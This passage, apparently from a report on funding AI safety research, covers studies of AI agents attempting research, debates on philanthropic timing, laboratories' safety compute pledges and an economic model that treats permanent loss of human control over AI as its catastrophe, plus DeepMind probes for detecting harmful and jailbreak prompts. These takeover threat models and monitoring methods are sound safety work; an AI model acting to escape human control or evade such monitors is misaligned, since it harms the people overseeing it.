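*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a very different kind of task. The agents had to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about how language models' personas are structured and controlled, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables has changed in ways that could make a model unreliable. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work.

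Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models and a separate budget for chips. Of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed systems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the first paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

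The agents mostly failed at deciding what to do. Both started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' ideas, then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing direction. Both finished with about 60% or more of their credit unspent, so a bigger grant wouldn't have helped them.

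The study covers only two papers. The reviewers co-authored the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same problems. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, so the type of task probably explains more of the difference than the model does. A funder should therefore estimate g separately for each kind of work. With r at 7% and h at 10%, a dollar saved for a year is worth $1.93 spent now on training fixes that agents will do at half the cost next year, but only $0.96 spent now on open questions that they can't yet answer. On those assumptions, the funder should pay people to work on the open questions now and leave the training fixes for later.

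### What to fund in the meantime

In 2014, long before AI agents could do research, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone working on a distant risk may therefore choose the wrong problem, duplicate work that others would have done anyway, or lack tools that people will build later. Ord thought early work on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. A tenfold increase in value over 25 years is growth of about 10% a year.

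Ord's argument favours doing other kinds of work early. The sooner people work out which problems deserve attention, which he calls course setting, the less effort is wasted. Early training gives people longer to use their skills, and an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought that using labour now for growth or better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much. He also accepted that research needing many successive steps might have to start early, but he was least sure about this factor.

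Ord was writing when surveys put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. A funder who now expects it within a few years has much less time to build a movement and so, by Ord's argument, more reason to fund direct research. Automation complicates this because some direct research may soon be much cheaper and could wait, though the rest still has to start now.

One approach is to fund work that AI will do badly or won't be able to do until later. Cotra recommends asking what AI will be worst at relative to people when it begins to transform research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that society can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. In a strategy note, David Africa recommends that funders stop paying people to implement experiments and invest heavily in researchers with good judgement. He thinks that AI is unlikely, within 18 months,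 to replace human judgement about whether a formal definition captures the right concern.

The July study supports Africa's view that judgement is still scarce, but the August study suggests that human judgement adds less once the problem has good benchmarks. His advice may also weaken training. Junior researchers often learn by implementing other people's experiments, so a field that stops paying for such work may later have fewer people with good judgement.

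Another approach is to prepare for automated research, for example by funding benchmarks, which agents need in order to work as Anthropic's did. When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to improve only one benchmark, their results didn't generalise, so funders would have to pay for several tests of each failure. Some dangerous failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too rare in weaker models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures and building software that turns a few examples into a realistic test. These investments will need upkeep, because the old tests may be too easy for more capable models.

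Funders could also prepare their own organisations and their grantees for automated research. Cotra wants grantees to keep testing whether AI can do their work, and funders to track how much of their giving pays for AI. In February, over 80% of Coefficient's grant money went on salaries. She expects most of it could eventually go on access to models or chips. If mathematical research becomes easy to automate first, for example, a funder could shift towards mathematical approaches to safety and pay for far more of that research.

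The third approach is to save most of the money for machine labour. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for doing most philanthropic spending during an intelligence explosion. They suggest that investments could grow 10- to 100-fold before then, and that donors could use AI workers rather than struggle to hire people quickly. They argue that donors shouldn't treat the arrival of AGI as a hard deadline. If that is right, h should be the chance that money stops being useful, which may be much lower than the chance that AGI arrives.

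With returns that high, the case for waiting barely depends on g. Money that grows tenfold in three years earns about 115% a year, and at that rate waiting is better unless h is above 54%. However, MacAskill and Davidson accept that waiting makes much less sense for small donors, who can give everything to today's best projects without running out of good ones. MacAskill also worries that large-scale philanthropy may require a long process of trial and error that no amount of AI labour can shorten.

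MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, according to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026). That reply, published by the grantmaking platform Manifund, recommends 30–50%. Ignoring investment growth, the donor would then give away roughly 10–18% of its remaining money each year instead of 1.5%.

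Her main argument is that other donors also own AI shares. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the relevant funding. If AI shares rise tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but other donors could be giving $1 trillion a year, which would reduce the donor's share of the funding to about 1%. If impact is proportional to that share, giving now does about 50 times as much good. But most of the $1 trillion would probably go to other causes. If only 3% of it went to the same work, the donor would provide a quarter of the total, and giving now would do only twice as much good.

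Carol N also argues that new organisations need time to find useful work and earn trust, and that funders need practice before giving away huge sums. She says that handing AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would be like letting AI take over. This objection has some merit because errors could go undetected, and a funder in a hurry would have even less time to check the results.

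Although their percentages differ, the two sides partly agree. Carol N quotes MacAskill as saying that the best spending now is often whatever will let donors give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. In Forethought's October podcast, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why spending on AI labour during an intelligence explosion could be valuable, and why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. The July podcast suggested giving control irrevocably to independent foundations bound by a constitution, so that donors couldn't abandon their original aims during a long wait. Such a foundation could also decide in advance what evidence of useful automated research would make it start spending, which would help with the hesitation Cotra fears.

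## Dividing a laboratory's compute between safety, capability and customers

AI laboratories control the models and many of the chips that automated safety research will need. They also want those chips for capability research and for serving customers. Until a laboratory can get more chips, any extra compute for safety has to come from capability research or customer service.

### Pledges and measured shares

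OpenAI made the best-known commitment in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). It promised to devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a new Superalignment team, which was to do much of the work.

OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only chips the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the promised amount would equal only 2.5% of its total by July 2026. The timing was also unclear. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing one source, that the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% at first and most of it in the last year.

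About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. Most said the shortage got worse after Sutskever tried and failed to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months into the four years, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

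All these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The sources also described one team's allocation, whereas OpenAI had promised the compute to the whole problem and expected many teams to contribute, so other teams' work might have counted towards the 20%. There was no agreed way to measure the 20%, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

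According to Gan, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024. A laboratory could meet this target without giving a third of its compute to safety, because budgets also pay for salaries and ethical use covers more than preventing catastrophe.

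*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposes legal minimums for how leading laboratories use their compute. In one example, each laboratory would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise as regulators learned how to enforce it. The group spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

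In its September 2026 post *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs*, which Gan cites, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. That estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. Labelling is difficult because some work, such as training models to follow instructions, serves both customers and safety.

| Who | Share for safety | Share of what | Status |
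|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, spread over four years | Pledge, unmet according to Kahn's sources |
| Bengio and others, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Recommendation |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 25%, starting at about 5% | All of a laboratory's compute | Proposed legal minimum |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 6% | Research compute in one week | The company's own estimate |

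These percentages aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic's accounts can be used to convert them roughly. Gan infers from the registration statement for the company's stock market listing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the other 73% all went to research, safety received about 4.4% of the total. Some of that 73% served free users and Anthropic's own staff, which would make the safety share lower. The AI Futures Project's 25% would be nearly six times the 4.4% estimate.

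Other proposals don't set a share. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government encourage companies to move resources out of the risky work once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Those resources would go into serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors but doesn't require the companies to reserve any compute for safety research.

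### Gan's model of the choice

The AI Futures Project's minimums would leave little compute for capability research, and the Institute for Progress would take resources from risky automated research. Extra safety compute could also come from customers, and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. His paper is a single-author preprint, described here in its November 2026 version. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output. He also published an interactive version of the model.

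The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Throughout this period, one laboratory divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

At full speed, the laboratory gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Its total compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at this monthly rate:

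F′ = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here φ(F) measures how fast research proceeds with help from a model of capability F, and it grows tenfold over the period. At full speed, the laboratory finishes in 18 months. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress to 71% of its previous pace. This delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because the laboratory reaches the later stages at a later date, when it has more compute.

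Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by:

S′ = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

When a laboratory gives safety the usual 5% of its compute, half of its learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

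The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard, or chance of it per month if it hasn't already happened, is:

hazard = (h + k × F′) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger from each additional month of using a model of a given capability. The second, k, is the danger from each further increase in capability, regardless of how quickly it happens. Knowledge reduces both, and each additional 0.69 units halves all later hazard. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

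Slowing capability research therefore raises risk by exposing the world to each dangerous model for longer, but lowers it by leaving more time for safety knowledge to build up before the next model arrives.

In Gan's model, customers value the square root of their compute multiplied by the quality of the AI serving them. A regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe within two limits. The first is a service budget, which caps the value customers lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5% of what they would receive during the takeoff period at full speed, or about two average months of service. The second is a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline stands in for a rival that might otherwise overtake the laboratory, but the model doesn't include the rival, so it can't show how a competitor would respond to a slowdown.

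The danger levels are assumptions too. The AI Futures Project offered figures "for the sake of example": an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and about a 40% chance under a system of independent risk assessments. Gan adopted all three, but treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the beginning and chose a rate of learning that would produce that reduction. This rate makes safety research quite productive, since each month of it at the usual 5% share lowers all later hazard by about 8%, though nobody has measured the true figure.

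### What customers gain when development finishes

Taking compute for safety from customers reduces their service during the takeoff period but does not delay development. Taking it from capability research leaves customers' compute unchanged, but they wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and its share of the compute becomes free. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months.

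The harm from that delay depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. Gan compares two extremes. Under full redeployment, customers immediately receive 95% of all compute and safety keeps 5%, so finishing late postpones a large improvement in service. Under no redeployment, customers can't use any of the freed compute and stay at 45%, so they lose much less by waiting.

In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can move between uses, and says that demand has historically exceeded supply. It also warns investors that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Chips in a data centre built for training might be poorly suited to those needs once training stops.

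The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety when capability research has 50%, safety 14.8% and customers 35.2%. It expresses services lost as a percentage of the value customers would receive during the takeoff period at full speed.

| Source of the extra point | Services lost | Fall in H | Fall in H per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 0.033 | 0.026 |
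| Capability research, full redeployment | 2.11% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Capability research, no redeployment | 1.18% | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Taking the percentage point of compute from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up. Under full redeployment, this advantage doesn't make up for the loss from finishing late, so customers are the better source. Under no redeployment, capability research is better. The two sources are equally good if customers would receive 63.5% of compute after development finishes, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Customers are the better source only if their share would be above it.

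### Spending safety compute early

If customers fund all the extra safety work at a constant rate, the service budget determines the split. With capability unchanged, reducing the customers' share to i costs them this fraction of their services:

1 − √(i ÷ 45%)

Setting this equal to 11.5% gives a customer share of 35.2%, which leaves 14.8% for safety. The safety share almost triples, but learning speeds up by only about 36%. Even so, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

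Changing the safety share over time does considerably better than keeping it fixed, for the same total loss to customers. Gan tested rules that change the shares once and rules that change them at several levels of capability.

| Rule | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if capability research may also pay, no redeployment |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shares | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| Two stages | 52.1% | 51.1% |
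| Twelve stages | 51.0% | 50.1% |

Under full redeployment, allowing cuts to capability research makes practically no difference at this budget. Under no redeployment, allowing them improves a twelve-stage rule by less than one percentage point. At baseline, then, a good schedule matters more than the choice of which activity loses compute. Gan searched only these restricted kinds of rules, and his numerical method can't guarantee that he found the best rule of each kind.

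Under the best two-stage rule, safety gets 25.8% of compute until capability has risen 30% of the way, and 5% after that. Early safety work is valuable because the knowledge lasts and protects against all later hazard, three quarters of which comes in the second half of capability development. Giving safety a share of compute early also takes less value from customers, because the laboratory has less compute and weaker models at the start. Capability grows slowly at first in this model, so the 30% point comes around month 12 of 18. By Gan's formulas, only about 43% of the value of customer services comes before then.

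The case for starting early depends on two assumptions that favour it. The first is that learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. In the baseline, a 5% share is eight times as much compute at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning, but produces no more knowledge. The second, which resembles an existing worry about AI, is that better models make capability research ten times as fast but do not help safety research. If AI helps both equally, the best time for safety work could be later.

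The best schedule would raise safety's share relative to the customers' share only if safety research became at least 5.5% more productive each month, which is close to doubling every year. Over the whole takeoff period, it would need to become more than 3.2 times as productive. Even that might not be enough, because knowledge gained late has less remaining hazard to reduce. Gan's main test of rising productivity assumes only a threefold increase, so it can't reverse the result.

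The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It criticises keeping compute shares constant because most of the extra time gained comes earlier, when capabilities are low. When Gan's model favours slowing capability research, the slowdown usually comes near the start, so that all later stages benefit from the extra knowledge. This disagreement is largely about how much better safety research will become as AI improves.

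### When the cheaper source changes

Gan varied the inputs to see when the funding threshold moves far enough to change the answer. A threshold above 100% means taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, no matter how much compute customers can use.

| Change from the baseline | Funding threshold | Cheaper source, full redeployment | Cheaper source, no redeployment |
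|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Customers | Research |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research | Research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers | Customers |
| Value of extra customer services diminishes faster | 239.9% | Research | Research |
| Value of extra customer services diminishes more slowly | 42.9% | Customers | Customers |
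| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Research | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers | Customers |
| Service budget is 34.5% instead of 11.5% | 106.5% | Research | Research |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Customers | Research |

The starting share matters because compute has diminishing returns in capability research. Giving up one percentage point delays the finish by only 0.09 months for a laboratory that already puts 65% of its compute into capability. The answer under full redeployment changes at a research share of about 64%.

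The baseline values customer services at the square root of their quantity, Q^0.5, and the two rows on customer services use Q^0.25 and Q^0.75 instead. With Q^0.25, customers get much less value from additional compute when they already have plenty. As their share shrinks, they lose more value from each further cut, and this loss rises quickly. They also gain less from the large increase when development finishes. Both effects favour taking compute from capability research.

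If most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, giving safety more compute achieves little, while slowing capability research gives all safety learning more time. But if safety research is very unproductive, a slowdown mainly prolongs the world's exposure to dangerous models. It is then better to take compute for safety from customers than from capability research, even if customers couldn't use any of the freed compute.

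A larger service budget favours cutting capability research because customers lose more from each further percentage point of compute taken from them as their share shrinks. It also matters more where the compute comes from. With a budget of 69.1%, six times the baseline, the best twelve-stage rule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30.0% risk of catastrophe. Allowing cuts to capability research lowers this risk to 21.1% under full redeployment and 14.5% under no redeployment. At the baseline budget, allowing those cuts lowered the risk by less than one percentage point in either case.

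Gan cites evidence about the research share, one of the most important inputs. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers, rising to at least 73% in early 2026. The 73% figure is above the 64% at which capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute even under full redeployment. But it includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic's true research share could still be below 64%. Gan also cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. The cheaper source could therefore differ between laboratories, or change for the same laboratory within a year.

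Gan cites estimates that when the price of language models falls by 1%, customers' use of them rises by slightly more than 1% in the short run. In his framework, this implies that the value of extra services diminishes very fast, perhaps according to Q^0.1. The threshold would then be 59,989%, which shows how sensitive the model is to the value of extra services, which nobody has established. Customers may respond more to lower prices once they have had time to build products around AI, which would bring the threshold down.

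Both pieces of evidence count against the baseline answer that customers should give up compute under full redeployment. Gan concludes that a laboratory like Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability research, not by taking it from customers who already can't get all the compute they want. This is a reasonable reading of uncertain accounts, but the laboratory has an incentive not to slow capability research, because that research helps it stay ahead of rivals. Gan's regulator counts that benefit only through the deadline.

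### Choosing a share before knowing how safety research works

A regulator would have to set a rule before learning how productive safety research is. Gan uses minimax regret to test whether this matters. This method picks the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. He considers 13 safety "technologies", or ways safety research might work. In some, safety research is less productive, its results only partly carry over to stronger models, or danger continues after development finishes. In others, safety compute also makes models more capable, which he calls spillover.

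He checked 11,804 ways of dividing compute into constant shares. For each technology, regret is the chosen rule's risk of catastrophe minus the lowest risk that a regulator who knew the technology could reach with the same set of rules. At the baseline budget under full redeployment, the chosen rule gives 50% of compute to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers.

| How safety research works | Risk at full speed | Risk under the chosen rule | Regret, in percentage points |
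|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.00 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.00 |
| Results partly fail to carry over to stronger models | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0.00 |
| Learning grows with the amount of compute | 59.2% | 35.2% | 0.00 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.44 |
| Learning grows with compute, and safety work advances capability | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.90 |

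Ten of the 13 technologies have no spillover. For these ten, regret is at most 0.28 percentage points at every budget Gan tested, with or without redeployment, and at most 0.15 at the baseline budget.

The preferred rule hardly changes for two reasons. First, without spillover, safety compute affects only knowledge, so the regulator knows in advance how much each rule will reduce customer service and delay development. The same rules are therefore feasible whether safety research turns out to be strong or weak. Second, the ranking of those rules stays nearly the same. A regulator who will use the whole service budget for safety anyway gains little from learning exactly how well the research works.

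With spillover, extra safety compute also speeds up capability research, so development finishes sooner and customers lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this could allocate even more compute to safety without customers losing more than it had expected. If spillover were the only change from the baseline, this would reduce the risk to about 53.2% instead of 58.7%. Knowing in advance whether there was spillover would eliminate the worst regret of 5.90 points, while knowing whether safety research was weak would not change it.

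A rule can have low regret and still work badly. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen rule leaves a 96.8% chance of catastrophe, but its regret is zero because no affordable constant rule on Gan's list does better. Regret also tends to be small when every option leaves the risk close to 100%.

Ignorance could also do more harm in a case that Gan did not test. Without redeployment, it is better to take compute for safety from customers than from capability research if safety research is less than about 14% as productive as in the baseline, but the least productive technology he tested is at 25%. When he varied other inputs, such as the starting research share, regret was at most 1.13 points without spillover and between 7.2 and 10.7 points with it. The contrast between the two is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 0.28.

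### Safety work that also advances capability

Spillover also makes a minimum safety share hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project expects most AI research to contribute to both safety and capability. A laboratory knows far more than a regulator about the purpose of its experiments, so it could meet a 25% safety minimum by relabelling capability research.

The group proposes requiring laboratories to publish the code and results of work done with their safety compute. A laboratory that used this compute to make models more capable would pay the full cost of the work while its competitors shared the benefit. Auditors would then mainly need to check that the laboratory had published, which is easier than judging the purpose of each experiment.

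If laboratories had to publish everything, they might keep their newest models and code out of safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that most need it. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for others. Alternatively, auditors could keep the work private, verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the laboratory would gain from any capability insights. The regulator would then adjust the minimum to account for that gain.

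A laboratory would also have to classify each workload before an auditor could check a safety minimum. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement says that the company assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Even accurate records wouldn't show how much the safety work had advanced capability.

With the AI Futures Project's example shares of compute, the capability gains from safety research could determine whether a laboratory meets Gan's 12-month deadline. The Project assumes that putting 25% of compute into safety would advance capability as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. Gan assumes the same ratio in his spillover cases. By his formulas, cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of compute would delay the end of the takeoff period by about 15 months without spillover and about 10 months with it.

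Neither the group nor Gan measured that ratio, but a small trial could help. The AI Futures Project recommends that government and companies pilot a safety minimum of about 5–20%. It suggests starting at the low end, where little harm would result even if laboratories effectively spent all of it on capability research. Auditors could use the pilot to estimate how much the published work improved the laboratories' models before anyone set a larger share.

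## Whether earlier estimates have held up

A funder can compare its old estimates with what happened afterwards. If a project is now worth less than the funder expected, the shortfall has two parts:

estimate then − value now = (estimate then − value then) + (value then − value now)

The left-hand brackets contain the mistake the funder made at the time, and the right-hand brackets contain the effect of later changes, such as a new AI model that makes the research unnecessary. Funders can address mistakes with better evaluation and changing conditions with more frequent reviews. The available studies measure substitutes for value, such as published work, completed milestones and citations.

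### Small grants after two years

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small, speculative grants, many of them for AI safety. Its *April 2019* (2019) report describes how the fund's managers chose 21 grantees through a mixture of independent votes and discussion. They accepted applications for another two weeks because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after the deadline.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what 23 grants from that round and one in November 2018 had produced after at least two years.

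| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30–40%, but by his own figures 48% of the grants and 41% of the money did at least as well as expected. The true rate depends on the six grants he could find little about, and would be 74% of grants if all six succeeded. Those six averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others. He first took silence as a sign of failure, then followed up on some grants and learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

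His ratings measure how each grant did against what he thought the fund expected, not how valuable it was. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected because average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. But he didn't know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor. His ratings also put results far above expectations in the same category as modest successes. If a few grants produce most of the value, as many funders believe, the size of the best result matters more than the success rate.

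The review has other limits. Sempere relied mainly on brief online searches, left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and, to avoid embarrassing grantees, published only two evaluations as examples. His categories also don't show whether the grants that managers were most enthusiastic about did best. He noticed that people who had already done similar work tended to succeed more often. A fund could choose better by favoring such people, though it would then miss those who can't afford to work unpaid until they have a record.

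### How well a funder's staff predict milestones

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has tested its staff's judgement on a larger scale. When staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the group will reach a milestone within a year. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed 743 predictions that staff had later marked true or false. These covered work as varied as farm animal welfare and vaccines, so they don't measure accuracy on AI safety alone.

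Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. The score has three components:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Here p, the share of predictions that came true, was 51%. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Prieto puts resolution at 0.037 (0.25 would be perfect), which implies a calibration error of only about 0.004.

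Staff would get the same resolution by sorting their predictions into two equal groups, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did. Open Philanthropy could therefore estimate fairly well how many of 100 milestones its grantees would reach, but it was much worse at predicting which ones, the ability a funder needs when choosing between two grants.

Staff were too confident when they felt almost certain. They gave only eight of the scored predictions a probability above 90%, and slightly more than half of those came true. The sample is tiny, but a forecaster who was right 95% of the time would get five or fewer out of eight correct less than 1% of the time. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the study, a reader argued that slight overconfidence in several other probability ranges added up to stronger evidence of overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a line relating actual frequencies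 to stated probabilities. A slope of 1 would be ideal, and a lower slope means the forecasts were too extreme. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.77 to just under 1.

The true accuracy may be lower, because the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. Another 487 predictions were overdue but unscored, often because staff would only check them when considering a renewal. On the other hand, staff typically spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast. Luke Muehlhauser thinks people can improve their calibration through reflection and practice, but need to gather more information to improve their resolution. Prieto wasn't sure this would be worth the extra time.

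Some predictions were also only indirectly related to a grant's effect on the world. Staff gave an 80% chance that they would want to renew one grant, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think another grantee's work very good. Both predictions could come true even if the staff and the expert misjudged the research.

Predictions about distant events were no less accurate than those about the near future, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that looked hard. Only 13% of predictions looked four or more years ahead. Better evidence on long forecasts is hard to find. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts covering at least ten years and concluded that many were too vague to score. Even precise questions can take years to settle. Of the 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 42 were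 still open in June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

GiveWell, which funds global health, found that its grant forecasts had been slightly too optimistic. Some were about analyses that its own researchers planned to do but hadn't finished when the forecasts came due. If an established charity evaluator misjudges its own schedule, a safety funder should expect similar delays from new research groups.

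### Whether review scores predict research output

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, have rated far more proposals than any AI safety funder. Panels of scientists rate each proposal, and the NIH mostly fund those with the best ratings. Two studies of the same grants reached conflicting conclusions about whether these ratings predict what researchers go on to produce.

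Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, traced the results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. The relationship held after Li and Agha accounted for applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions. The review panels therefore seemed to know something about the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

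Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016), in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, reanalysed the data using only the 102,740 grants that panels had ranked in the top 20%. They chose this range because the NIH had become much more selective, with success rates often as low as about 10%, so panels were mostly choosing among strong proposals. Within this group, scores predicted productivity poorly.

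Removing the weaker proposals makes any score look less useful. Suppose scores and later output have a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants, and both are normally distributed. Scores then explain 25% of the variation in output. Among the top fifth of applicants by score, the correlation falls to 0.26 and scores explain only 7%, even though the panels are just as skilled.

The two teams also asked different questions, so both findings can be true. Li and Agha had over 130,000 grants, enough to detect a modest average difference between better-scored and worse-scored ones. Fang and colleagues asked whether a panel could pick the more productive of two good proposals, and a modest average difference doesn't help much with that. Neither team could see what rejected applicants would have done with the money, so neither could evaluate the decisions to fund or reject, which probably mattered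 most.

For a safety funder, this suggests using scores to screen out weak proposals and paying little attention to the order of those near the top. The 2025 expert survey also supports this, since its broad groups were more reliable than its exact ranks. But AI safety is younger than medicine and has less agreement about what good work looks like, so a safety funder's reviewers will probably do no better than the NIH's.

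### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Research programmes can also lose their expected value after they start. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an AI model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Ideally, each feature would match a concept the model uses, so people could read the features to see what the model was doing. In an April 2024 update, the team said its two main goals were to scale the method to larger models and to study the basic science behind it.

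Eleven months later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, announced that they were giving this research lower priority. They had reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something. So they tested whether the method could help recognise prompts from users who intended harm, including prompts with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

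The researchers compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one property from a model's internal activity. They trained both methods on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples of unfamiliar kinds. The linear probe was nearly perfect. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One using about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

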